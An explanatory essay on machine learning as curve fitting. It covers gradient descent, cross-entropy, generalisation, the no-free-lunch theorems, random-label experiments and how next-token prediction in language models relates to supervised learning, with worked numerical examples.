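# Supervised and self-supervised learning as curve fitting, and what next-token training implies about language models

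## What does it mean to fit a function to past data?

Supervised learning is the part of machine learning in which a program fits a function to examples paired with the right answers, such as photographs of animals paired with the animals' names, or houses paired with their sale prices. In self-supervised learning, the answers come from the data. The program hides part of a picture or a text and fits a function that predicts the hidden part from the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin as functions that predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text.

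Supervised and self-supervised learning are both curve fitting, because in each a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a function so that its outputs match recorded data. Many people conclude from this that a language model, as a curve fitted to old text, knows nothing, cannot reason about causes and cannot go beyond that text. Whether these conclusions follow depends on what fitting involves and what it leaves undetermined.

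### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

People fitted functions to records long before computers. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) starts with the births and deaths that a pastor, Caspar Neumann, recorded in Breslau in the late 17th century. In 1693 the astronomer Edmund Halley smoothed Neumann's figures into a table of how many residents were alive at each age: about 1,000 in the first year of life, 855 in the second, and so on, out of about 34,000 in all. The table gave the odds that a person of a given age would die within a year. Halley used those odds to price life annuities, which pay their owner a fixed sum every year until death. He did this without a theory of why people die when they do.

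An age and the count that goes with it would now be called a data point, which consists of an input, x, and a target, y, the output the function should give for x. A target is called a label if a person or a measurement supplied it separately from the input. The function comes from a family of functions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine which member it is. Windows on Theory's *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on a computer science blog, calls them "knobs". A function can fit the data well without correctly describing what produced them. Ptolemy's earth-centred model of the planets had many knobs, and it predicted the sky better than Copernicus's first sun-centred model, which had fewer and got the big picture right.

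The family of functions y = wx has one parameter, w. To fit it to the data points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), a program needs a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. A common choice is the average squared error. With w = 0, the function outputs 0 everywhere, the squared errors are 4, 16 and 36, and the loss is about 18.7. With w = 2, the loss is zero.

You can find w = 2 by eye, but you can't fit millions of parameters that way. The usual method is gradient descent, which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy invented in 1847 with astronomical predictions in mind. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, or how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program computes these slopes, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In the example, with a step size of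 0.05, w goes from 0 to 0.93, then 1.43, then 1.70, and gradually approaches 2. A step size of 0.25 is too big, so w goes from 0 to 4.67, then to −1.56, and gets farther from 2 with each step.

Neural networks, functions built from many layers of simple units, usually get their parameters from stochastic gradient descent. Each step takes less computation than in ordinary gradient descent because it estimates the slopes from one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, instead of the whole data set. Hardt and Recht point out that Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, a machine that sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes, already used this method.

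### Classification, softmax and cross-entropy

Fitting y = wx is regression, because the target is a quantity. In classification, the target is one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog and horse. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of mistakes. A tiny change to a parameter almost never changes whether an answer is right, so the slope of that loss is zero nearly everywhere. Practitioners instead have the function output a probability for each class and compute the loss from those probabilities.

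The function first produces a score for each class, which can be any number. The softmax turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the function gave to the correct class, and the cross-entropy loss is the average of this over the data.

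| Class | Score | e to the score | Probability | Loss if this class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| Horse | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

A function that gave each of the three classes a probability of one third would have a loss of 1.10 whatever the animal was. Giving "cat" a higher probability leads to a lower loss if the animal is a cat and a much higher one if it is a horse. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. If the photograph shows a cat, the slopes are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so a step of gradient descent raises the score for "cat" and lowers the other two. Training a language model uses the same arithmetic, with the possible next words or pieces of words as the classes.

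### Generalisation and held-out data

A low loss on the training examples is easy to get and doesn't show that the function will work on new inputs. A program that stored every example and looked up the answers would have a training loss of zero, but it would have no answer for a new photograph. People want generalisation, which means good performance on inputs that were not in the training data. To measure it, they keep some examples, called test data, out of training and compute the loss on them at the end.

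This practice relies on learning theory's assumption that every example, in training and in testing, is drawn independently from the same probability distribution, called the training distribution. We want to know the average loss over that whole distribution. We can't compute it because we only have a sample, so we use the average over the sample instead. Hardt and Recht call the difference between the two averages the generalisation gap. A small gap alone doesn't make a function useful. For example, a function that always outputs 0 has about the same loss on old examples as on new ones, but it is nearly always useless.

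If a function is fixed before anyone looks at a sample, a standard inequality limits how far its error rate on that sample is likely to be from its true error rate. With 10,000 test examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the true error rate is no more than about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. This guarantee doesn't apply to the training data, because the program picked the function for doing well on those examples, so estimating the true error rate this way requires separate test examples.

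### Three points and many curves

The line y = 2x passes through (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). So does the curve

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for every value of c, because the added term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 4 the line gives 8 and the curve gives 8 + 6c. With c = 1 that is 14, and with c = −2 it is −4. In fact any number whatever is the prediction of some curve that fits the data perfectly. Staying between the data points is no protection either. At x = 2.5 the curve gives 5 − 0.375c, so with c = 100 it predicts −32.5.

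Most people would still answer 8, even though the three points are equally compatible with 14. They choose 8 because of an inductive bias, a tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the same data equally well. This bias can come from restricting the family of functions, for instance to straight lines through the origin. It can also come from a method that allows all the curves but prefers some of them, such as those with small c.

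The bias can also come from the fitting procedure without anyone planning it. Suppose a program fits both w and c by gradient descent. The extra term is zero at all three data points whatever c is, so changing c doesn't change the loss. Gradient descent therefore leaves c at its starting value, which doesn't depend on the data. After fitting, a program that started with c = 0 predicts 8 at x = 4, while one that started with c = 5 fits the data just as well but predicts 38.

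### The no-free-lunch theorem and Hume

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, show that no learning method can do without such a bias and simply follow the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give an example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the previous mornings, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, including the rule "expect the opposite of what has happened so far".

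The general theorem is that, averaged over every possible labelling of the inputs with equal weight, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen. With two labels, they do as well as a coin toss. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses a version that can be proved by counting. In this version, a statistician who wants no bias gives equal probability to every function from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of outputs. Each observation eliminates the functions that disagree with it. Among the remaining functions, all possible outputs at an unseen input are still equally common, so the statistician has learned nothing about the output there.

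The weakness of this argument is that it counts all labellings equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that critics objected to this early on, because if all labellings are equally likely, the world is pure noise and learning is impossible by construction. It is unsurprising that all methods perform equally well in such a world, and this gives no reason to think they do in ours. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore defend a weaker claim that doesn't depend on averaging: any method that draws conclusions from data alone fails in some situation where another method succeeds. This is enough to show that every such method has a bias that will be wrong in some situation.

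David Hume made an argument closely related to this result in 1748. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he asked why anyone who has found bread nourishing expects the next loaf to nourish too. Logic alone cannot justify the expectation, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot justify it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that "the future will be conformable to the past", and defending that assumption by its past success is circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents these as the two horns of a dilemma. Sterkenburg and Grünwald place the no-free-lunch theorems on the first horn, since a given learning method could do badly without contradiction.

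Hume's problem of induction applies to everyone who learns from experience. If extrapolating from past cases meant that a language model knows nothing, the same would be true of a person who expects food to be filling because it has been before. An argument against language models in particular needs a more specific premise.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up a point from the philosopher Elliott Sober that offers a way to live with the problem and suits machine learning rather well. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but the same assumption need not underlie them all, so each can be considered case by case. If x is a number of cinema tickets and y is their price, what people know about tickets gives them a good reason to set c to zero. That assumption still needs a defence, as does whatever the defence relies on, but people can at least examine it.

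### Networks that fit random labels

Large neural networks raise the same issue more sharply because their families of functions are so flexible. Statisticians used to expect a family that can fit anything to predict badly, because it would fit the noise in the data along with the pattern. They call this overfitting. According to Windows on Theory, three researchers argued in 1992, partly on these grounds, that the neural networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception, but this turned out to be wrong.

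In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how flexible the networks are. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and replaced the training images' labels with random ones. One frog might now be labeled a truck and the next a ship, which left no relation between pictures and labels to learn. They then trained standard image networks on this data without changing the settings.

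The networks fitted the random labels anyway. One of them, a small version of the Inception design with about 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, but 85.75% on the test images. The networks could still fit the training data when random noise replaced the pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the fit to random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on about a million images.

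So a perfect fit can come with excellent or worthless predictions, and it cannot by itself explain why a network generalises. The flexibility of the family cannot explain it either, because it was the same in both runs. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plainer network on the true labels, with three layers of 512 units and slightly more parameters than the Inception model. It too fitted the training labels perfectly, but it got only 52.39% of the test images right, 33 points below the Inception model. Since the data and the fit were the same, the gap must come from how each network, together with its training, determines the outputs that the data leave open.

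No one has yet settled exactly what bias a large network has, or why it suits real photographs. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews the most popular answer, which is that training tends to find a simple function among all those that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues had already shown part of this for linear models, where stochastic gradient descent ends up at a solution whose parameters are small overall. The idea would also help explain double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict, but once the model is big enough to fit all the training data, the error can fall again. The explanation would be that a larger family contains more functions that fit the data, perhaps including some simpler ones.

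Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied, and they have a point. Older theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole family of functions, where a simple family is one that cannot fit just any data, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. What counts as simple also depends on the notation. Let g stand for the curve with c = 1. In a language that has g as a basic symbol, the wiggly curve is just "g", and the straight line is "g minus (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)". Networks may well prefer functions that look simple to people, but any explanation of why such functions predict well has to involve the world that the data come from.

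### Two senses of "historical data"

Every fitted function is trained on data recorded beforehand. This is one meaning of the common objection that a model is based only on historical data, and it is not a problem by itself. If new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, the age of the data makes no difference. For example, if a bent coin's chance of heads stays the same, last year's tosses are as useful for estimating that chance next year as they were last year.

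The objection can also mean that the future may differ from the past. That is a claim about the world, and it may be true of house prices but false of the boiling point of water. Where it is true, past and future data don't come from a single distribution, and guarantees that assume they do no longer hold. Testing on held-out data doesn't solve this, because those data normally come from the same collection as the training data, so they are just as old and have the same gaps. Hardt and Recht warned in 2021 that even small natural changes in the source of the data could make the best predictive models of the time perform much worse.

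It is not always clear what the distribution is. Hardt and Recht suggest trying to imagine a random sample of spoken English sentences. We would have to decide whose sentences to include and from which year. The text used to train a language model raises the same difficulty, and we need experiments to find out how far such a model can succeed outside its training distribution.

New cases can differ from old ones in ways other than time, such as place. Halley's figures came from Breslau, but King William III was selling annuities in England. Pricing those annuities from Halley's table meant assuming that English buyers died at the same rate as the people of Breslau, and no one could have tested that assumption with another century of Breslau's records.

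## How does next-token prediction differ from learning from labelled examples?

Next-token prediction trains a model to give high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next in a text. The loss and the parameter updates are the same as for an image classifier that learns from labelled photographs. The two methods differ in where the targets come from, how many there are and what they describe.

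### One photograph and one sentence

A photograph that someone has labelled "cat" yields one training pair, while the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" in a collection of text yields five if we treat each word as one token.

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| The pixels of the photograph | cat |
| The | capital |
| The capital | of |
| The capital of | France |
| The capital of France | is |
| The capital of France is | Paris |

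Developers usually put a marker at the start of a text, which gives a sixth pair with "The" as the target.

The cross-entropy loss applies to both kinds of pair in the same way, so a programmer can use the same code for either. An image classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on the photograph, and a language model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 has the same loss on the last pair. The slope of the loss with respect to the target's score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in both cases, so gradient descent pushes both scores up equally hard.

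Language models and image classifiers also have the same kind of last layer. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, describe the design that most neural language models share. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called features, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. To score a token, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The last layer of an image classifier does the same with the features of a picture and one list for each class.

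A language model therefore ends in a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, many more than the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Once an image classifier has output its probabilities for a photograph, it is finished. With a language model, a program can pick a token according to the probabilities, add it to the text and run the model again on the longer text. This is how chatbots write. It also means that the classifier, applied repeatedly, assigns a probability to every possible text. The chain rule of probability gives the formula:

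P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T is the last, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives the six words of the example sentence the probabilities 0.05, 0.002, 0.7, 0.03, 0.4 and 0.9, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, about 0.00000076. The six losses are 3.00, 6.21, 0.36, 3.51, 0.92 and 0.11. They add up to about 14.1, which is minus the logarithm of that product. Lowering the total loss on a text is therefore the same as raising the probability the model gives the whole text.

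The chain rule holds exactly for any probability distribution, and it provides a manageable way to write one down. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10²⁸ texts of six tokens, far too many to list with a probability for each. A classifier with 50,000 outputs can give the probability of any of these texts when used six times, once per token. By contrast, an ordinary image classifier gives the probability of "cat" given a photograph, but no probability for the photograph itself.

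### What changes when the text supplies the targets

Someone had to look at the photograph and decide that "cat" was the right label. The writer of the sentence had already supplied "Paris" for their own purposes, so a program can collect that target at almost no cost, which was a large part of the appeal. Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), a post on the company's research blog, calls supervised learning a bottleneck for building more general models, since it is impossible to label everything in the world.

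Labels also specify a task. Whoever chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes decided which distinctions would matter, and training on the labels doesn't require a network to record whether a cat is asleep. Next-token prediction has no such task built into its data, and the same loss applies whether the next token completes a date, a rhyme, a sum or a line of code.

The targets also differ in what makes them correct. A label is a judgement about the input, so it is wrong if an annotator calls a fox a cat. A next-token target is a record of what the text contains. If a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the target after "is" is "Sydney", which is correct as a record of the page even though the statement is false. The loss measures how well predictions match the text, so it favours true statements only to the extent that the text is accurate.

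In next-token prediction, there is often no single right answer. Saunshi and colleagues give the example of "The food was", which "delicious", "expensive" or "bland" could follow. A large collection of text contains the same input with all three targets, so no function can match them all. The loss is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs after that input.

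Another difference matters mainly to theorists. Learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently, but the five pairs from the sentence about France are not, since each input contains the one before it. Kong and colleagues instead treat whole documents as the independent examples, each with its own hidden context. In their model, "beer" and "wine" are more likely throughout a document about friends in a bar.

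### Bits of target and bits of knowledge

Labels provide far less information than next-token targets. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million labels, so together they carry at most about 13 million bits, or 1.6 megabytes, which is about the size of one phone photo.

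For comparison, Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a family of freely downloadable models released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Its vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so each target could carry up to 17 bits, or about 600 trillion bits in total. Real text carries much less because it is partly predictable. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter when the reader knows the preceding 100 letters. At four letters per token, Qwen3's training text would carry around 140 trillion bits, about 11 million times the ImageNet figure. This estimate is rough because the training data also included computer code and text in more than 100 languages.

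Bits measure how unpredictable the targets are, so we can't conclude that the language model learned 11 million times as much. A string of random letters and spaces is as unpredictable as such a string can be, and it carries 4.75 bits per character, nearly five times as much as English. The random labels that Zhang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images carried about 166,000 bits, none of which could help a model classify new images.

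Much of the surprise in real text is of this useless kind. Randall Balestriero, a researcher on self-supervised learning, gives an example in Podchaser's interview *Prof. Randall Balestriero* (2025). If a sentence states how many minutes someone spent watching a film, a reader can't predict the exact number and doesn't need it to understand that the person sat somewhere for a good while. Useful facts can carry very few bits. For a model that already gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, another copy of the sentence about France provides about 0.014 bits. The number of target bits limits how much information a model can get from the targets, but it doesn't measure how much of that information is useful.

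### From Shannon's book to GPT-3

Shannon's *Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) describes an early form of next-token prediction. Its simplest word model picks each word independently, according to how common it is in English. The next model picks each word according to how often it follows the one before. Shannon generated this second kind of text by hand. He opened a book at random, chose a word, turned to another page, read until the word appeared again and wrote down the word that came after it. The output included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which he found not at all unreasonable. He wrote that it would be interesting to go further, but that the labour became enormous.

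Shannon later used people as the predictors. A person guessed an unseen passage one letter at a time, and Shannon revealed the right letter after each wrong guess. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the person guessed 89 correctly. When the person could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon explained such scores by saying that everyone who speaks a language unknowingly has an enormous knowledge of its statistics. The estimate of one bit per letter comes from these experiments.

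Counting which words follow which quickly stops working as the context grows. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, nearly 30 times the number of tokens in Qwen3's training text. Most longer contexts given to a model never appeared in its training text, so a table of counts has no entries for them. Neural language models, which researchers had developed by the early 2000s, replace the table with a fitted function. They represent similar words with similar lists of numbers, so what the function learns from one context carries over to others like it.

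In 2013 researchers at Google released word2vec, a small, fast network that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. It rests on an idea from 1950s linguistics that a word's surroundings partly determine its meaning. Other researchers then used these lists as inputs to systems they trained on labelled data.

For GPT-1 (2018), OpenAI kept these two stages but made the first much larger. It trained a network of about 117 million parameters to predict the next token in some 7,000 unpublished books. For each task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it then added a new output layer to a separate copy of the network and trained that copy on labelled examples.

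In 2019, OpenAI tested what GPT-2 could do without the second stage. To get a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after an article and let the model continue. GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, often did better when the input began with a few worked examples of the task. These looked like labelled training data, but they were only part of the text to continue, and no parameter changed in response to them. Today's chatbots go through further training after the next-token stage, some of it on chosen answers and some by reinforcement learning.

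### Why predicting words helps with labelled tasks

It isn't obvious why a model trained to continue text should be any good at sorting film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues start from the observation that many classification tasks are sentence-completion tasks in disguise. Add "This movie is" to the end of a review, and compare the probability of "good" with that of "boring". For news articles, "This article is about" does the same job. More generally, a classifier can give each word in the vocabulary a positive or negative weight, multiply the weights by the next-word probabilities and add up the results. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if this works well with the true probabilities. For natural tasks they prove that

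classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here, ε is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss exceeds the lowest possible value. τ is the classification loss that would remain even with the true next-word probabilities. B is the largest weight that any word needs, which is small if words that indicate the label, such as "good", are likely to come next. γ, which is at most 1, is roughly the share of the training text that resembles the task's inputs. A better next-word predictor has a smaller ε, which tightens the bound, but cutting ε to a quarter only halves the second term.

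This guarantee is weak. Suppose ε is 0.01 and film reviews make up a thousandth of the text. Even with B equal to 1, about the smallest value that allows τ to be near zero, the second term is about 4.5. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a loss of only 1 under one of the standard losses that the theorem covers. The bound is loose because it allows for all the model's errors to fall on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for models whose errors are spread more evenly.

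Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They took a small GPT-2, kept its parameters fixed and trained linear classifiers on its outputs. The tasks included telling positive from negative sentences in film reviews and sorting news articles into four topics.

| What the classifier used | Film reviews, % correct | News topics, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's 768 features | 87.5 | 90.7 |
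| Probabilities of about 30 relevant tokens | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| 768 random mixtures of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 58.5 |
| Retraining the whole model on the labels | 91.4 | 94.5 |

About 30 next-token probabilities therefore contain most of the information needed for classification. Adding a prompt such as "This movie is" raised those scores to 85.4% and 86.1%, as the completion idea predicts. But the features did better than the probabilities, and Saunshi and colleagues say their theory may not fully explain why.

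For a narrow task, training on labels alone can work nearly as well as next-token training. Balestriero describes an experiment in which his team trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters, starting from random values, on roughly 20,000 labelled examples. The tasks included judging sentiment and naming the type of job in an advertisement. The models did not overfit badly, and some matched models that had first learned to predict text. But a model trained this way can do only the task its labels cover. If it learned to name the type of job, it cannot compare the pay of two jobs. Balestriero thinks next-token training is worthwhile when people want open-ended answers or can't foresee the questions.

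Balestriero places the two methods at the ends of one spectrum. At one end, a sentiment label gives the answer to a single coarse question about a text. Adding more questions leads toward the other end, next-token prediction, where the question for every token in the vocabulary is whether it comes next.

### Masked words and predicted representations

A program can also hide tokens other than the next one. Google's BERT (2018) learned by masked prediction, in which the program blanked out about 15% of the tokens in a passage and the network predicted them from the words on both sides. In the example sentence, it might predict "France" from "The capital of" and "is Paris". The targets are still tokens, and the loss is still cross-entropy. Seeing both sides helps with understanding a finished text. However, BERT's separate predictions can't be multiplied to get the probability of the whole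 text, unlike the next-token probabilities in the chain rule, so BERT is poorly suited to writing.

Masked autoencoders apply the idea to pictures by hiding patches of an image and training a network to fill in the missing pixels. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks the approach goes wrong when applied to images. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika, he says that predicting words is manageable because there are finitely many of them, so a model can give each one a probability, but that no one knows how to do this for all possible frames of a video. Most of the detail in the next frame is not in the earlier ones, so training a network to predict every pixel wastes effort on that detail.

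LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers that may leave details out. A second network uses the representation of the visible part to predict the representation of the missing or future part. LeCun likens this to prediction in physics. For example, the ideal gas law predicts the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount, without using the positions of individual molecules.

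A JEPA has a problem that next-token prediction avoids. If its encoder gives the same output for every input, its predictions become perfect but useless, which researchers call collapse. A language model can't reach perfect prediction this way because the text fixes its targets. In a JEPA, the targets come from a network that changes during training, so designers must add something that keeps the representations informative.

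LeCun's argument is much stronger for video than for text, as he partly grants. After working on video prediction for at least ten years, he was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for language. Balestriero would extend the argument to text because he thinks tokens are too fine-grained, as with the number of minutes in the film. But a language model can spread its probability over the plausible numbers instead of guessing one, and the cross-entropy loss rewards it for doing so. The remaining drawback is the effort that goes into getting such details right.

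The evidence for images is mixed. *Position* (2026), a paper on learning from unlabelled images, notes that masked autoencoders do very well on ImageNet, although filling in pixels can favour features that are not the most useful for recognising things. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes compelling advantages in both approaches and says that practitioners lack clear guidelines for choosing between them.

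### Is it really supervised learning?

Researchers have never agreed on a name for learning without human-labelled examples. In a 2016 keynote at a machine learning conference, LeCun used "predictive learning" for what many people called unsupervised learning. By 2019 he preferred "self-supervised", because "unsupervised" was "both a loaded and confusing term". In *Rethinking supervised learning*, Hernandez-Garcia (2020) describes these changes and argues that the new names are mostly branding. A standard textbook definition of supervised learning already covers targets that a program collects automatically, so next-token prediction counts as supervised learning under that definition.

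Hernandez-Garcia also argues that no learning is truly unsupervised, because every method needs prior assumptions, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. But if every assumption counts as supervision, the term applies to all learning and no longer distinguishes anything. *Position* makes the narrower and more defensible argument that people who train on unlabelled images still guide the result through the data they collect and the objective they choose. The same is true of whoever decides which web pages go into a language model's training text.

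Next-token prediction uses the ordinary classification loss, so mathematically it is the same kind of training as supervised classification. The equivalence is harder to show for image methods that have no explicit targets and learn by comparing pictures. Typically, a program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give the two copies similar representations. In *The Birth of Self Supervised Learning* (2024), Balestriero and LeCun prove that these methods also have the same training objective as supervised learning, and that only the labelling of the data differs.

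For example, a supervised program given two photographs of cats and two of dogs also gets four labels. A program that learns by comparing photographs instead gets an answer for each of the six pairs, which is "same" for the pair of cats and the pair of dogs, and "different" for the other four. These answers are enough to sort the photographs into two groups, but not to name the groups.

Suppose a network turns each photograph into features, and a linear layer predicts the labels from those features with the least possible squared error. That error is the sum of R_ij × G_ij over all pairs of photographs i and j, including each photograph paired with itself. R_ij depends only on the features, and G_ij is 1 if the two photographs share a label and 0 if they don't. The labels affect the error only through the table G, so a program that has G can train the features just as well as one that has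 the labels.

Self-supervised programs aren't given labels such as "cat" and "dog". They treat two copies of one photograph as the same and everything else as different, which in effect makes each photograph its own class. Balestriero thinks this explains why the features they learn are useful for so many tasks. A network trained on the label "cat" learns to treat all cats alike and can discard whatever distinguishes them. If every photograph is its own class, the network has to keep those details, which may be useful for a later task.

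Luthra, Yang and Galanti (2025) prove a related result in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive methods also push the representations of different photographs apart, which is a drawback when the photographs show the same kind of thing. A supervised version avoids this by never pushing apart members of the same class. They prove that the self-supervised loss approaches the supervised one as the number of classes grows, because two photographs picked at random then rarely share a class. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) starts from the supervised objective and derives a self-supervised one as an approximation to it.

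These results depend on the comparisons being right for the later task. Balestriero and LeCun (2022) show in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods* that self-supervised training yields the same representation as supervised training, up to a rotation that makes no difference to a linear classifier, if the groupings in the table of comparisons include those the task needs. Someone has to choose alterations that meet this condition. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when turned upside down, but turning handwritten digits upside down will train the network to treat a 6 and a 9 as the same.

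## What would a perfect next-token predictor have to compute?

A perfect next-token predictor would give every possible next token its true probability given the preceding text. Those probabilities depend on whatever produced the text, such as its author, its subject or the rules of arithmetic. To predict them correctly, the predictor has to infer something about these causes from the text alone, which for some texts is much harder than writing the text was.

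### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that in the training distribution, "The food was" continues with "delicious" 50% of the time, "expensive" 30% and "bland" 20%. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

A model that gives each of the three words a probability of 1/3 has an average loss of 1.10. A model that gives "delicious" 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each has a higher loss, 1.26, even though "delicious" is the most common word.

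No model can have an average loss below 1.03, the loss of the true probabilities. If p is the true probability of each word and q is the model's, the model's average loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by the sum of p ln(p/q) over the words, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For any positive number z, ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only when z is 1. Setting z to q/p shows that the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of p(q/p − 1), which is the sum of the q's minus the sum of the p's, or 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence is the negative of the sum of p ln(q/p), so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only if q equals p for every word.

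The same argument applies to each context separately, as Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, point out. A model with the lowest possible loss must therefore give the true probabilities after every context that the training distribution can produce. The loss that remains is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is to someone who already has the true probabilities:

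average loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the true probabilities

Training can shrink only the divergence. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the notes to a lecture for mathematicians, gives the usual formula for how the loss falls as developers build bigger models and train them on more text:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. L∞ is the entropy, which remains no matter how large N and D become.

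Nobody knows the entropy of English exactly. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average model loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits, which agrees with Shannon's estimate of one bit per letter. But since the divergence can't be negative, a model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. We can't tell from the loss alone how close a model is to perfect, because we don't know how much of the loss is entropy. Shannon thought that the uncertainty about the next letter levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 characters. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek ran four language models on web pages and found that the loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, so text from several pages back still helps.

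### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random, tosses it repeatedly, and records each result as H or T. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10%. The predictor receives only the letters, with no label for which coin produced them. Across many such texts, half the letters are H, so a predictor that had learned only this frequency would assign heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss.

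Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a much better forecast. Coin A produces two heads in a row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and coin B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The coins were equally likely at the start, so after two heads the probability of coin A is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. The probability of another head is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

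| Tosses so far | Chance of coin A | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HH | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| HHT | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| HT | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In every row, the forecast is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the chance of coin A, so you can work out that chance from the correct forecast. To get these forecasts right, a predictor must therefore in effect infer which coin is in use, although the training text contains only H and T. It doesn't have to remember the whole text, because only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. For example, HHT gives the same forecast as H.

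For any set of possible sources, the right forecast is the average of what each source would predict, weighted by how probable the text so far makes that source. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, writes this as

P(next token | text) = Σ P(source | text) × P(next token | source, text)

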